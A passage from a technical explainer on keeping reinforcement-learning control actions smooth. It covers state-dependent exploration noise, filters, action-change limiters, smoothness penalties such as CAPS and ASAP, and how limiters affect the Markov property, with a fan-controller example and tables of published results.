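### State-dependent exploration

Raffin and colleagues' own method, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), makes the noise a function of the state. It works as follows.

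The policy network first converts the state into a list of features z(s), the values in its last layer before the output. The preferred action is a weighted sum of these features. The algorithm then draws a second set of weights θ_ε at random from a bell curve and uses them to compute the noise from the same features:

$$a = \mu(s) + \theta_\varepsilon\, z(s)$$

It keeps the noise parameters θ_ε for n steps before drawing new ones. During those steps, the same state always produces the same action, and similar states produce similar noise.

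Suppose the fan's network has two features with values 0.8 and 0.6, and the random weights are 6 and −2 percentage points. The noise is 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 points. Thirty seconds later the features are 0.82 and 0.58, and the noise is 3.76 points, a change of 0.16. If the algorithm now draws new weights of −5 and 4, the noise becomes −1.78 points, a jump of about 5.5 points with no change in the room.

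Setting n to 1 gives fresh noise at every step. Setting it to the length of an episode (one complete trial of the task) gives state-dependent exploration, the original method that Raffin and colleagues adapted. That method fed the state itself into the noise function, so the size of the noise grew with the number of state variables. It also kept one set of weights for a whole episode, which limited exploration in long episodes.

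Learning algorithms such as SAC need the probability of each action. With gSDE this is easy to calculate, because the noise is a linear combination of independent Gaussian weights and is therefore Gaussian too. If weight i has standard deviation σ_i, the noise in a given state has standard deviation √(Σ σ_i² z_i²). The algorithm can therefore also learn how large the noise should be.

If gSDE redraws the weights every eight steps and the features barely move, the noise has a root-mean-square change per step of about half its standard deviation. Autoregressive noise with ρ = 0.875 has the same root-mean-square change, but gSDE concentrates the change in one step out of eight, where the jump is as large as with independent noise.

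Raffin and colleagues compared several kinds of exploration on four simulated walking and running tasks in PyBullet, an open-source physics simulator. They trained SAC ten times per method for a million steps each. The networks learned only between episodes, so that updates to the policy didn't add jumps of their own. To measure smoothness during training, they defined a continuity cost:

$$C = 100 \times \text{average of}\left(\frac{a_{t+1}-a_t}{\text{width of the action range}}\right)^2$$

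The table shows the mean return and its standard error, followed by the continuity cost, which is 0 for a constant action and 100 for an action that jumps from one end of its range to the other at every step. Parameter noise perturbs the policy network's weights instead of its output.

| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 ± 102; 2.6 | 2,600 ± 364; 2.0 | 1,661 ± 270; 1.8 | 2,216 ± 40; 1.8 |
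| Independent noise | 2,994 ± 89; 4.8 | 3,394 ± 64; 5.1 | 2,434 ± 190; 3.6 | 2,225 ± 35; 3.6 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise | 2,692 ± 68; 2.9 | 2,849 ± 267; 2.3 | 2,200 ± 53; 2.1 | 2,089 ± 25; 2.0 |
| Parameter noise | 2,834 ± 54; 2.9 | 3,294 ± 55; 2.1 | 1,685 ± 279; 2.2 | 2,294 ± 40; 1.8 |
| gSDE, new weights every 8 steps | 2,850 ± 73; 4.1 | 3,459 ± 52; 3.9 | 2,646 ± 45; 2.4 | 2,341 ± 45; 2.5 |
| gSDE, every 64 steps | 2,970 ± 132; 3.5 | 3,160 ± 184; 3.5 | 2,476 ± 99; 2.0 | 2,324 ± 39; 2.3 |
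| gSDE, every episode | 2,741 ± 115; 3.1 | 3,044 ± 106; 2.6 | 2,503 ± 80; 1.8 | 2,267 ± 34; 2.2 |

With new weights every eight steps, gSDE made training smoother than independent noise did, lowering the continuity cost by 15 to 33 percent. Its returns differed by about two standard errors at most, so there was no clear gain or loss in performance. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was smoother still, but its mean returns were 6 to 16 percent lower. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise had a fixed size while SAC adjusts the size of its own noise. López and Cruz kept the overall size of the noise equal and found no significant gain from correlation.

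Raffin and colleagues conclude that parameter noise also reduces performance, but in their results the loss is large only on Hopper. On the other three tasks, parameter noise performed within about 5 percent of independent noise, with roughly half the continuity cost.

The benefit of gSDE was clearer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from data gathered by its latest policy. After two million steps, PPO's mean returns were 20 to 55 percent higher with gSDE than with independent noise. With PPO, though, the results depended heavily on how often the algorithm redrew the weights.

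The row without exploration noise shows how much the policy itself changes the action. Its cost of 1.8 to 2.6 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 13 to 16 percent of the action range per step, so these robots' actions would still have changed substantially even with perfectly smooth noise.

The continuity cost is also a poor measure of the largest change because it is an average. An agent scores 2.0 if it changes its action by 14 percent of the range at every step, but also if it keeps its action constant for 49 of every 50 steps and changes it by the whole range on the remaining one.

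### Filters and action repetition

A filter acts on the whole output, including the policy's own jumps. The most common one moves the executed action a fixed fraction α of the way from its previous value to the proposed action u_t:

$$a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_{t-1} + \alpha\,u_t$$

Subtracting the previous action from both sides gives

$$a_t - a_{t-1} = \alpha\,(u_t - a_{t-1})$$

If the proposals stay between a_min and a_max and the first executed action does too, every later executed action is a weighted average of values in that range and so stays in it. The difference in brackets can't be larger than the width of the range, so

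$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \alpha\,(a_{\max}-a_{\min})$$

This is a hard limit, and it holds for an untrained policy as well as a trained one, provided the designer clips the proposals to the range before filtering them. If Gaussian noise enters the filter unclipped, the limit no longer holds.

The fan's speed can vary from 20 to 90 percent, a 70-point range, so a filter with α = 1/14 never changes it by more than 5 points per step. But the filter responds slowly. Suppose the fan runs at 60 percent and the policy chooses 90. A limiter with δ = 5 reaches 90 in six steps, or three minutes. The filter moves only 2.1 points at the first step and less at each one after, so it takes 32 steps, or 16 minutes, to cover nine-tenths of the distance. The filter also delays harmless changes. It spreads a 3-point adjustment over many minutes, though the limiter would let it through at once.

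Other filters with bounded inputs have caps as well. If h_k is the weight that the filter gives to the proposal from k steps ago, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{2}\,\sum_{k}|h_k - h_{k-1}|$$

with h_{-1} = 0. For a plain average of the last n proposals, the sum is 2/n and the cap is the width of the range divided by n. Averaging 14 proposals therefore caps the fan's changes at 5 points too, and it completes any change in 14 steps.

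When applied to noise alone, the first-order filter turns independent draws into autoregressive noise with ρ = 1 − α, but it also reduces the standard deviation. With α = 1/14, a standard deviation of 10 points falls to 1.9. The designer can compensate by making the noise larger before filtering, up to the point where the range limit clips most of the draws.

Action repetition is cruder. The agent holds each action for n steps before choosing again, and can't respond to anything during that time. This reduces the number of changes by a factor of n but doesn't limit their size, so a fan that changes speed only every four minutes can still jump from 20 to 90 percent.

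The table compares these methods for the fan. The first column of numbers gives the root-mean-square change when the policy holds steady at 60 percent with 10 points of added noise, ignoring the few draws that reach the range limit. The last column gives the number of steps to get from 60 to 87 percent after the policy starts outputting 90 percent, without noise.

| Method | Change from noise (points) | Largest possible change (points) | Steps from 60 to 87 percent |
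|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 14.1 | 70 | 1 |
| Autoregressive noise, ρ = 0.9 | 4.5 | 70 | 1 |
| Each action held for 8 steps | 5.0 | 70 | 1 to 8 |
| First-order filter, α = 1/14 | 0.7 | 5 | 32 |
| Average of 14 proposals | 1.0 | 5 | 13 |
| Action-change limit, δ = 5 | at most 5 | 5 | 6 |

Adding a filter to a policy trained without one can cause oscillation. The policy learned with corrections that took effect at once, so it keeps correcting while the filter delays them. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* cites earlier work in which a filter added after training could cause oscillations that never died out, and recommends training with the filter in place. Even then, its simulations showed some oscillation, which the paper attributes to the filter's lag. Delay can also be dangerous when the system needs a quick correction.

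### The tendon-driven robot

In an experiment by Raffin and colleagues, damage occurred even though the agent's commands had an action-change limit. The robot was the tendon-driven one mentioned earlier, an elastic neck for a humanoid. Thirty times a second, the agent chose how much to raise or lower the force in each of four tendons. Each change was limited to 5 newtons, and the force in each tendon had to stay between 10 and 40 newtons. The task was to bring the head to a target position and orientation within five seconds.

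They began with ordinary independent noise but had to stop early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons, which rubbed against their bearings and would eventually have broken.

The paper states the two force limits only in its description of the setup. It describes no other setup for the run that ended early, so the limits very probably applied to it too. If so, every command stayed within both a range limit and an action-change limit while the damage built up.

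With a limit of 5 newtons per step and 30 steps a second, the force can still change by 5 newtons 30 times a second, alternately rising and falling, indefinitely. It can also cross its whole range in a fifth of a second. Friction wears a tendon a little each time it slides, so the damage depends on the total movement, which the limit bounds only loosely.

Making the force vary gradually was not enough either. Because the noise entered the increments, each force was the previous force plus a bounded random amount. Successive forces were therefore already strongly correlated, but the directions of successive changes were still independent.

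A smaller limit might have spared the tendons, but Raffin and colleagues didn't try one and give no measurements of the wear, so we can't tell from their experiment what limit would be safe. The experiment does show that a limit chosen without regard to wear may not prevent it.

They then trained two controllers for two hours each. One used SAC with a low-pass filter that weakened variations faster than two cycles a second, and the other used gSDE without a filter. They compared both with an existing controller based on a physical model of the neck.

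| Controller | Position error (mm) | Orientation error (degrees) | Average change per step (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with low-pass filter | 1.98 ± 1.7 | 3.53 ± 4.0 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| SAC with gSDE | 2.65 ± 1.6 | 2.85 ± 2.9 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Model-based | 1.32 ± 1.2 | 2.90 ± 2.8 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

All three were about equally accurate, given the spread in the results, but the controller trained with the filter was nearly twice as jittery as the one trained with gSDE. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the filter hid the effects of jerky actions the policy proposed, so training did little to discourage them.

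gSDE was not the only safeguard in these experiments. On every real robot, Raffin and colleagues also added a small penalty for changes in the action and gave the network its previous action as an input. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about eight hours of interaction, with external tracking to stop it when necessary. A radio-controlled car learned to drive round a track in under half an hour, with a safety driver who intervened before crashes. Smooth exploration protected the motors, while people and monitoring equipment dealt with falls and collisions.

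### Penalties during training

Trained policies can oscillate with no exploration noise at all, so another line of work changes what the policy learns. Its starting point is Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which Mysore and colleagues published in 2021. As Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, CAPS subtracts two penalties from the quantity that the policy normally maximizes:

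$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\tilde s_t)\|$$

J is the usual objective and π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The temporal term compares the actions in two consecutive states. The spatial term compares the action in the current state s with the action in a nearby state s̃, which the algorithm creates by adding random noise to s. If a temperature reading of 24.9 °C leads to a fan speed of 60 percent and a reading of 25.0 °C leads to 75 percent, the spatial term pushes the two speeds closer together, which makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the thermometer.

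The weights λ_T and λ_S determine how heavily CAPS penalizes a change. This is a soft limit at most, because the policy can still make a large change when the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

A later method, L2C2, instead chooses nearby states at distances from the current state that depend on how far the state moves in the next step. The neighbourhood is therefore larger where the system changes quickly.

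Lee and colleagues object that CAPS treats useful changes and useless ones alike. Suppose the fan speed goes 60, 65, 60, 65 in one case and 60, 65, 70, 75 in another. Every change is 5 points, so the temporal penalty is the same. Their method, Grad-CAPS, penalizes the difference between consecutive changes instead:

$$\|(a_{t+1}-a_t)-(a_t-a_{t-1})\|$$

The zigzag now scores 10 at each step and the steady rise scores 0. A policy could also lower this penalty by shrinking all its changes, so Lee and colleagues scale it according to the net movement over the two steps. The penalty grows when the action ends up near where it began, as in a zigzag.

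In one test, agents followed a target moving along a cosine wave. CAPS reduced the average change per step from 0.29 with plain SAC to 0.09, but it followed the target less well, with a mean reward of −20.7 compared with −16.6 for plain SAC. Grad-CAPS reduced the average change to 0.17 and improved the mean reward to −14.2.

For safety, however, Grad-CAPS is less like an action-change limit than CAPS is, because it does not penalize a steady change, however large. If the fan slows from 60 percent to a stop in equal steps, the penalty is zero except at the beginning and the end, whether each step is 5 points or 30.

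Kwak and Hwang (2026) introduce ASAP, the most recent of these methods, in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*. They argue that the nearby states used in CAPS and L2C2 are artificial and may never occur. ASAP instead treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state.

To use this definition, the policy network gets a second output that predicts the next action from the previous state. One penalty trains the prediction to match the action the policy chooses, and another pulls the chosen action towards the prediction. The first treats the action as fixed and the second treats the prediction as fixed, so the designer can set their strengths separately. If sensor noise makes the policy choose sometimes 55 percent and sometimes 65 percent after the same previous state, the prediction settles near 60 percent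 and both actions move towards it. A third penalty is a variant of the one in Grad-CAPS.

This construction targets unpredictable variation. If a jump in the action follows reliably from the previous state, the prediction includes the jump, so the pull towards the prediction does not reduce it.

Kwak and Hwang measured smoothness by breaking the sequence of actions into frequencies and averaging their strengths, with more weight on higher frequencies. A lower score means smoother actions. The table gives their results with PPO on three of six simulated tasks.

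| Method | Ant, return | Ant, score | Hopper, return | Hopper, score | Walker, return | Walker, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,434 | 1.497 | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| CAPS | 2,185 | 1.259 | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 |
| L2C2 | 1,393 | 1.459 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,419 | 1.121 | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 |
| ASAP | 2,574 | 1.092 | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

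Averaged over all six tasks, ASAP lowered the score by 43 percent with PPO and 28 percent with SAC. Returns mostly did not fall much, but their standard deviations on the three tasks above ranged from 634 to 1,189, too large to distinguish most of the methods by return.

CAPS and Grad-CAPS had already achieved much of the improvement, each lowering the PPO score by about 37 percent by the same calculation. It is also unclear how much the new penalties add to Grad-CAPS. In the main comparison, Grad-CAPS scores 0.342 on Walker, slightly better than ASAP, but in a separate test of the components, the Grad-CAPS penalty alone scores 0.541. The two runs may have used different penalty weights, but ASAP's claimed gain on Walker depends on the 0.541 figure.

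In more realistic robot simulations, ASAP reduced a robot arm's average distance from its target from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. When the arm had to lift a cube, the score fell by 60 percent and the average return barely changed, but the spread of returns doubled. Kwak and Hwang suspect that suppressing oscillations restricted exploration and left some runs poorly trained.

### A penalty that follows a threshold

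With CAPS and its successors, the designer has to guess how heavy the penalties should be. The flight-control method avoids some of this guesswork by starting from the largest change the designer will accept. It is closer in purpose to an action-change limit than the other penalties.

The method controls a simulated 204-kilogram air vehicle flying at 948 metres per second. One network sets a target for how fast the nose should pitch up or down, and another moves a control surface to meet it. Both learn during the flight. At each step k, the algorithm predicts the next command and calculates

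$$g_k = \tfrac{1}{8}\,|u_k - \hat u_{k+1}|^4$$

where u_k is the present command and û_{k+1} the predicted one. It then adjusts the weight of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(g_k - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The threshold ε is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a change of 0.01 degrees in the control surface. λ rises when the predicted change exceeds this threshold, making the penalty heavier, and falls when the change is smaller. The rate η determines how quickly λ changes.

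When the penalty worked, it greatly reduced how much the control surface moved. Without the penalty, the surface moved by an average of 0.281 degrees per step. With η at 0.0045, the average fell to 0.0024 degrees, and no step exceeded 0.007 degrees once the policy had settled.

But the result was extremely sensitive to η. With η at 0.0044, only about 2 percent lower, the average change was 0.598 degrees, which was worse than with no penalty and close to the actuator's limit per step. Adding a low-pass filter reduced the average change to 0.0024 degrees. With η at 0.00448, the controls were the smoothest of all, but λ kept rising and the vehicle responded sluggishly. Its tracking error averaged 0.277 degrees in tests with altered aerodynamics, compared with 0.047 at the highest rate.

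The paper acknowledges that the rule can't guarantee every command stays within the threshold. Brief peaks still occurred after training whenever the tracking error crossed zero, but the actuator smoothed them out before they reached the control surface.

The protection also has a gap for large predicted changes. The fourth power makes large violations overwhelm small ones, so the algorithm updates λ only when g is small enough to be informative. For the control surface, a predicted change of more than about 0.54 degrees leaves λ unchanged. A limiter, by contrast, cuts a proposal by more the further it exceeds the limit.

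### Jumps in the state and the first trials

Most of these penalties try to make the policy a smooth function of its state. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant K, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input:

$$\|\pi(s)-\pi(s')\| \le K\,\|s-s'\|$$

Such a policy changes its action gradually only while the state changes gradually. If K is 4 percentage points per degree and the temperature reading jumps by 5 degrees, because a rack of servers starts up or a sensor fails, the fan speed can jump by 20 points. To keep the change within 5 points, K could be at most 1 point per degree. It would then take a 70-degree rise to move the fan from its minimum to its maximum speed, which would make the policy useless for cooling.

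Robots often go through sudden changes of state, for example when a foot hits the ground. In one target-following experiment by Lee and colleagues, the target jumped between two levels. The agent trained with Grad-CAPS followed it as well as plain SAC did, and its average change per step was almost the same, 0.14 compared with 0.15. It had learned to make the jumps that the task required. An action-change limit would have spread each jump over several steps, whether or not that helped.

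Some networks limit K through their structure, including LipsNet, which Kwak and Hwang combined with ASAP in one experiment. Limiting K this way makes the policy less sensitive in every state, including those it has never visited, whereas a penalty acts only on states in the training data. But the action can still change by up to K times the change in the state.

The other weakness of a penalty is that it acts late. It changes the network's weights a little with each update, so it has no effect before the first update and only a partial effect for some time afterwards. In Raffin and colleagues' simulations, SAC took 10,000 warm-up steps before learning began. With the same warm-up and one step every 30 seconds, the fan controller would run for 83 hours before a penalty could have any effect.

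The flight controller has the same difficulty because λ starts at zero. It took about 15 seconds to settle, and the paper warns that the vehicle can oscillate during that time if it starts with a random policy. The paper suggests starting with a policy that has already learned to fly safely in simulation.

CAPS also can't smooth the noise that the agent adds to explore while it learns, because its penalties compare the policy's preferred actions without that noise. Raffin and colleagues criticized CAPS for this, noting that it produced smooth final controllers but confined training to simulation. For an agent that learns on the real machine, the roughest commands may come at the start, when the critic's estimates are also least reliable. A limiter or a filter with bounded input works from the first step, without waiting for the policy to learn smoother actions.

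## Does the limit break the Markov property?

An action-change limit breaks the Markov property if the agent's state leaves out the previous executed action. The same proposed action in the same state can then have different effects, because the limit depends on a previous action that the agent can't observe. Adding that action to the state solves the problem and usually has few drawbacks.

### One proposal, two outcomes

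Suppose the fan's setting runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full speed), δ is 0.2, and the room never changes, so there is only one state. If the policy proposes 1.0, the limiter executes 0.2 when the previous executed action was 0, but 1.0 when it was 0.9. The fan therefore runs at different speeds for the same state and proposal.

To see how this misleads a learner, suppose the agent earns 1 per step at full speed, 0.9 per step with the fan off, and nothing at the speeds in between, where the fan rattles. The table shows the return, with a discount factor of 0.95, for an agent that proposes the same action at every step.

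| Previous action at the start | Always propose 1.0 | Always propose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| 0.9 | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| Average of the two | 18.1 | 16.3 |

A fan that starts at 0 would rattle for four steps on the way to full speed, so staying off is better. A fan that starts at 0.9 should speed up. A critic that receives only the state and the proposal can't represent this difference. If half of its data comes from each starting point, it learns roughly the averages in the last row and gives the proposal 1.0 the higher value in both cases, so the agent does 1.7 worse whenever the fan starts at 0.

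The averages also depend on the agent's recent behaviour. An agent that keeps proposing 1.0 soon collects most of its data at full speed, so the critic's estimate for 1.0 rises towards 20 even though the fan hasn't changed.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) isolates the error that such observations cause in Q-learning, a method that moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The paper treats the agent's state as a summary that the designer chooses and the agent updates from the old summary, the latest action and the new observation. For an action-change limit, a summary containing just the latest observation and the last executed action is enough.

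### Adding the previous action to the state

The augmented state is x_t = (s_t, a_{t−1}), and its successor is (s_{t+1}, a_t). Write L(u, a_prev) for the limiter's output when the policy proposes u. Whatever happened earlier, the probability that the next augmented state is (s′, b) is

$$P\big(x_{t+1}=(s',b)\mid x_t,u_t,\text{history}\big)=p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbf 1[b=a_t],\qquad a_t=L(u_t,a_{t-1})$$

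The last factor is 1 if b equals a_t and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side depends only on the augmented state (s_t, a_{t−1}) and the proposal u_t. The reward r(s_t, a_t) also depends only on these, so the Markov property holds again.

The Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of each choice, therefore applies too:

$$Q^*(x,u)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{u'}Q^*(x',u')\Big],\qquad a=L(u,a_{\text{prev}}),\quad x'=(s',a)$$

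The Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution. If two bounded candidate functions differ by at most d, substituting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, because the rewards cancel and the maxima differ by at most d. Repeating the substitution shrinks the difference to zero.

Liao and colleagues give essentially this proof for DD-SRad, but their Bellman equation takes the maximum over executed actions without requiring them to lie within δ of the last one. The restriction is needed because without it the equation describes a fan that can jump to any setting, and gives switching the fan off for one step a value of 0.9 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.9 instead of 18.

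With the restriction, the equation for executed actions is

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{|a'-a|\le\delta}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where a′ must also respect the range limit. The previous action has disappeared. A critic that receives the executed action doesn't need the one before it, because the executed action determines both the immediate outcome and the next allowed interval. The policy still needs it. So does any critic that estimates the value of a state before the agent has acted, as in PPO: in the example, the best return is 18 with the fan at 0 and 20 with the fan at 0.9.

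### When the state already contains the command

The designer doesn't need to add the previous command to the state if it can already be determined from the measurements. A fan's measured speed is enough if the fan reaches each commanded speed within the step. But if the command was 60 percent and the fan is still accelerating through 52, a limiter that works from commands allows 55 to 65, and the controller can't work out that range from the speed alone. The state then needs to include the command as well as the speed.

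In Raffin and colleagues' experiments with a tendon-driven robot, the limit didn't require extra inputs to preserve the Markov property. The policy's 16 inputs already included the current force in each of the four tendons, along with the tendon lengths, the current pose and the target pose. The policy chose a change in force, so the current force and that change together determined the next force. However, the small penalty on changes in the action also depended on the previous action, which was itself a change in force and can't be inferred from the current forces.

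### Four places where the past can enter

Limiters, penalties and correlated noise all make earlier actions matter, but they need different remedies, which also depend on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from data that the latest policy gathered, while off-policy algorithms such as SAC and TD3 also learn from older data stored in a replay buffer.

| Where the past enters | Extra policy input | Inputs to the critic Q | On-policy learning | Off-policy learning |
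|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter inside the environment | Previous action | State, previous action, proposal | Use the proposal and its probability | Store the proposal |
| Limiter inside the policy | Previous action | State, executed action | Use the proposal's probability | Store the executed action and limit the next one too |
| Penalty on changes in the reward | Previous action | State, previous action, executed action | Add the previous action to the state | Add the previous action to the state |
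| Correlated exploration noise | None | State, executed action | Account for the last noise value in the probability | No change for one-step updates |

The first two rows can describe the same physical limiter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arrangements for filters that replace a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, and proves that the best achievable value is the same in both. The proof assumes a convex allowed set that depends on the state, so it covers an action-change limit once the previous action is added to the state.

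For some algorithms, the choice makes no difference. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, draws actions at random and estimates only the value of states. Markgraf and colleagues showed that if it starts from the same weights, every update is identical in the two arrangements, because the rewards and states are the same and both arrangements use the probability of the proposed action. Their analysis leaves out PPO and SAC, which modify the basic update.

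With deterministic policies, the two arrangements differ in where the gradient is lost. As with clipping, several forbidden proposals lead to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. The critic is flat across these proposals if the limiter belongs to the environment, while the limiter itself has zero slope there if it belongs to the policy.

They illustrated this with a simulated quadrotor in a single fixed state, training a critic and then updating the policy for 50 steps. With the filter in the environment, the policy settled on a forbidden action that remained suboptimal even after correction. With the filter in the policy, it made no progress in the blocked direction and also missed the best action. Errors in the critic can sometimes help, because a critic that fits the flat region imperfectly may leave a slight slope there. Such errors can't help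 when the limiter's slope is exactly zero. In their larger experiments, aliasing did more harm with the filter in the policy, but with suitable penalties that arrangement matched or outperformed the other across a range of tasks. Those experiments used sets of states in which the system could remain safe, not limits on action changes.

The two arrangements also tend to use different penalties. If the filter is in the environment, designers usually subtract w‖u − a‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, a is the executed action and w is a weight. The critic's estimates then include expected future penalties, so the policy also learns to avoid situations where its later proposals would need correction. If the filter is in the policy, designers usually add a penalty to the policy's training loss, which covers only the current correction. Markgraf and colleagues propose removing this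 difference by training a second critic on future corrections.

Under an action-change limit, a policy that receives the previous action can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the limiter would have executed. A policy without that input can't determine the allowed interval. In the example, it would be penalized for proposing 1.0 when the previous action was 0 but not when it was 0.9, and it couldn't distinguish the two cases.

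If the designer subtracts λ|a_t − a_{t−1}| from the reward instead of using a limiter, the next state still depends only on the current state and action, but the reward also depends on the previous action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. An agent that ignores such a dependence behaves suboptimally. The paper's algorithms have to discover what the agent should remember, whereas the designer of an action-change penalty already knows that the agent should remember its previous action.

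CAPS and its successors mostly avoid this problem because they add their penalties to the policy's training objective, not to the reward. The critic can then learn from the unmodified reward.

Leaving out the action history may not matter much in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) rewarded agents for action sequences that a compression algorithm could shorten, so the reward depended on many earlier actions. Adding a recurrent network that summarized those actions changed the learned policies only slightly in three tasks. That reward doesn't penalize the size of each action change, so the result is at most weak evidence about penalties that do.

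Without a limiter or a penalty, correlated exploration noise leaves the environment Markov. A fan setting of 69 percent has the same effect whether it came from fresh noise or from noise that has persisted for ten steps. But the agent's actions now depend on earlier noise as well as the current state.

This doesn't affect one-step off-policy updates. They use what happened after a certain action in a certain state, which doesn't depend on how the agent picked the action. Updates that sum rewards over several steps can be affected, because those rewards also depend on the later actions.

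On-policy methods need the probability of each action, which correlated noise changes. Suppose the policy outputs a fan speed of 60 percent before noise is added, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps, and the last noise value was +10. The next action has a mean of 69 and a standard deviation of 4.4, but an algorithm that assumes independent noise uses a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. It also credits one action with the effects of a whole run of fast fan speeds, since noise that raises the speed once will probably keep it high for several steps.

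The designer can correct the probabilities by including the last noise value in the calculation. The error isn't always serious. PPO did well with gSDE, even though gSDE's probabilities also don't account for how long the noise persists.

### Which action to store

An off-policy algorithm repeatedly draws old steps from the replay buffer to train its critic. It must train the critic on the same kind of action, proposed or executed, that it will later give the critic as input.

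Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four options for what the algorithm learns from: the proposal, the proposal with a penalty for corrections, the executed action, or both the penalized proposal and the executed action. They suggest that the proposal suits on-policy learning and the executed action suits off-policy learning. In their tests on a pendulum and a quadrotor, penalizing corrections improved training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) similarly advises that on-policy algorithms must store the proposal, while off-policy ones may store either.

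On-policy algorithms need the proposal because clipping distorts the distribution of executed actions. Suppose the fan is at 0.5, so the limiter allows 0.3 to 0.7. If the policy's bell curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 69 percent of draws fall outside that interval, and the limiter moves them to exactly 0.3 or 0.7. The executed actions have no ordinary probability density at those two points. Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof by Gros and colleagues that the gradient remains unbiased if the algorithm uses the probability of the proposal instead of the executed action.

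DD-SRad avoids this problem except where a joint has no room to move, because each executed action corresponds to exactly one network output. The algorithm can calculate the executed action's density by dividing the output's density by the slope of the mapping. Liao and colleagues argue that on-policy algorithms will still make poorer use of limits that differ greatly between joints, because one noisy score for the whole action gives less information about each joint than the critic's gradient does, but their experiments used only off-policy algorithms.

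For off-policy learning, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a complete procedure for a filter that keeps a system within a safe set. The buffer holds both the proposed and the executed action, and the critic learns from the executed one. To calculate the critic's target, the algorithm draws a new proposal for the next state and filters that as well:

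$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\Big[Q\big(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}\big)-\alpha\log\pi(u_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad a_{t+1}=\text{filter}(u_{t+1})$$

The method uses the lower of two critics' estimates for Q and omits the part in brackets when an episode has ended. With an action-change limit, the filter for the next action must be centred on a_t, the action executed in the same stored step. A buffer that also stores a_{t−1} contains enough to rebuild both augmented states.

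Omitting the second filtering step causes a large error in the fan example. Suppose the fan is off for one step, with a reward of 0.9, and the policy then proposes 1.0. The limiter would execute 0.2 and the fan would speed up gradually, so the correct target is 0.9 + 0.95 × 16.3 = 16.4. If the algorithm uses the unfiltered proposal, it takes the value of actually running at full speed, which is 20, and calculates a target of 19.9. The critic learned that value from steps where the fan was already running fast. The estimate is accurate for those steps, but the limiter doesn't allow full speed when the fan has just been off.

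The same mistake can occur when the algorithm updates the policy. If the critic learned from executed actions but the policy update uses unfiltered proposals, the policy learns to propose jumps that the limiter shortens. Using proposals to train both the critic and the policy is at least consistent, as in the clipping baselines of Liao and colleagues.

The last term in the formula is SAC's bonus for unpredictable actions. It depends on the spread of the proposals, so the policy can increase it through variation that the limiter then removes. The paper adds a penalty to keep proposals close to what the filter allows.

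*Safety Filtering While Training* also warns that a policy trained with a filter can become dependent on it. A policy that has learned to propose 1.0 and rely on the limiter to raise the fan gradually would jump straight to 1.0 if someone removed the limiter after training.

### What the extra memory costs

A controller with 10 states and 11 fan settings has 10 × 11 = 110 augmented states, and a policy stored as a table needs an entry for each. A critic that uses executed actions also needs 110 entries, one for each combination of state and action. It would need the same number without a limit, because the limit changes only which entries the algorithm compares at the next step. A critic that uses proposals needs an entry for each combination of augmented state and proposal, which makes 110 × 11 = 1,210.

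Adding the previous action to a neural network's input takes one extra input per action dimension, or 17 for the simulated Humanoid. The main drawback is that the agent needs more data to learn how the best action varies with the previous one.

Other limiters and filters may need more memory. A limit on how fast the change itself can vary needs the last two actions, which gives 10 × 11² = 1,210 augmented states. The previous section's average of 14 proposals needs the last 13 proposals, which gives about 345 trillion states. A first-order filter that caps the fan's changes at the same 5 points needs only its last output.

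Delays cause the same growth. If an action takes effect m steps after the agent chooses it, the agent must know which actions are already waiting. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, analysed the usual repair, which adds all m waiting actions to the state. They showed that policy iteration, a classic planning algorithm, can then need a number of iterations that grows in proportion to

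$$|S|\,|A|^m$$

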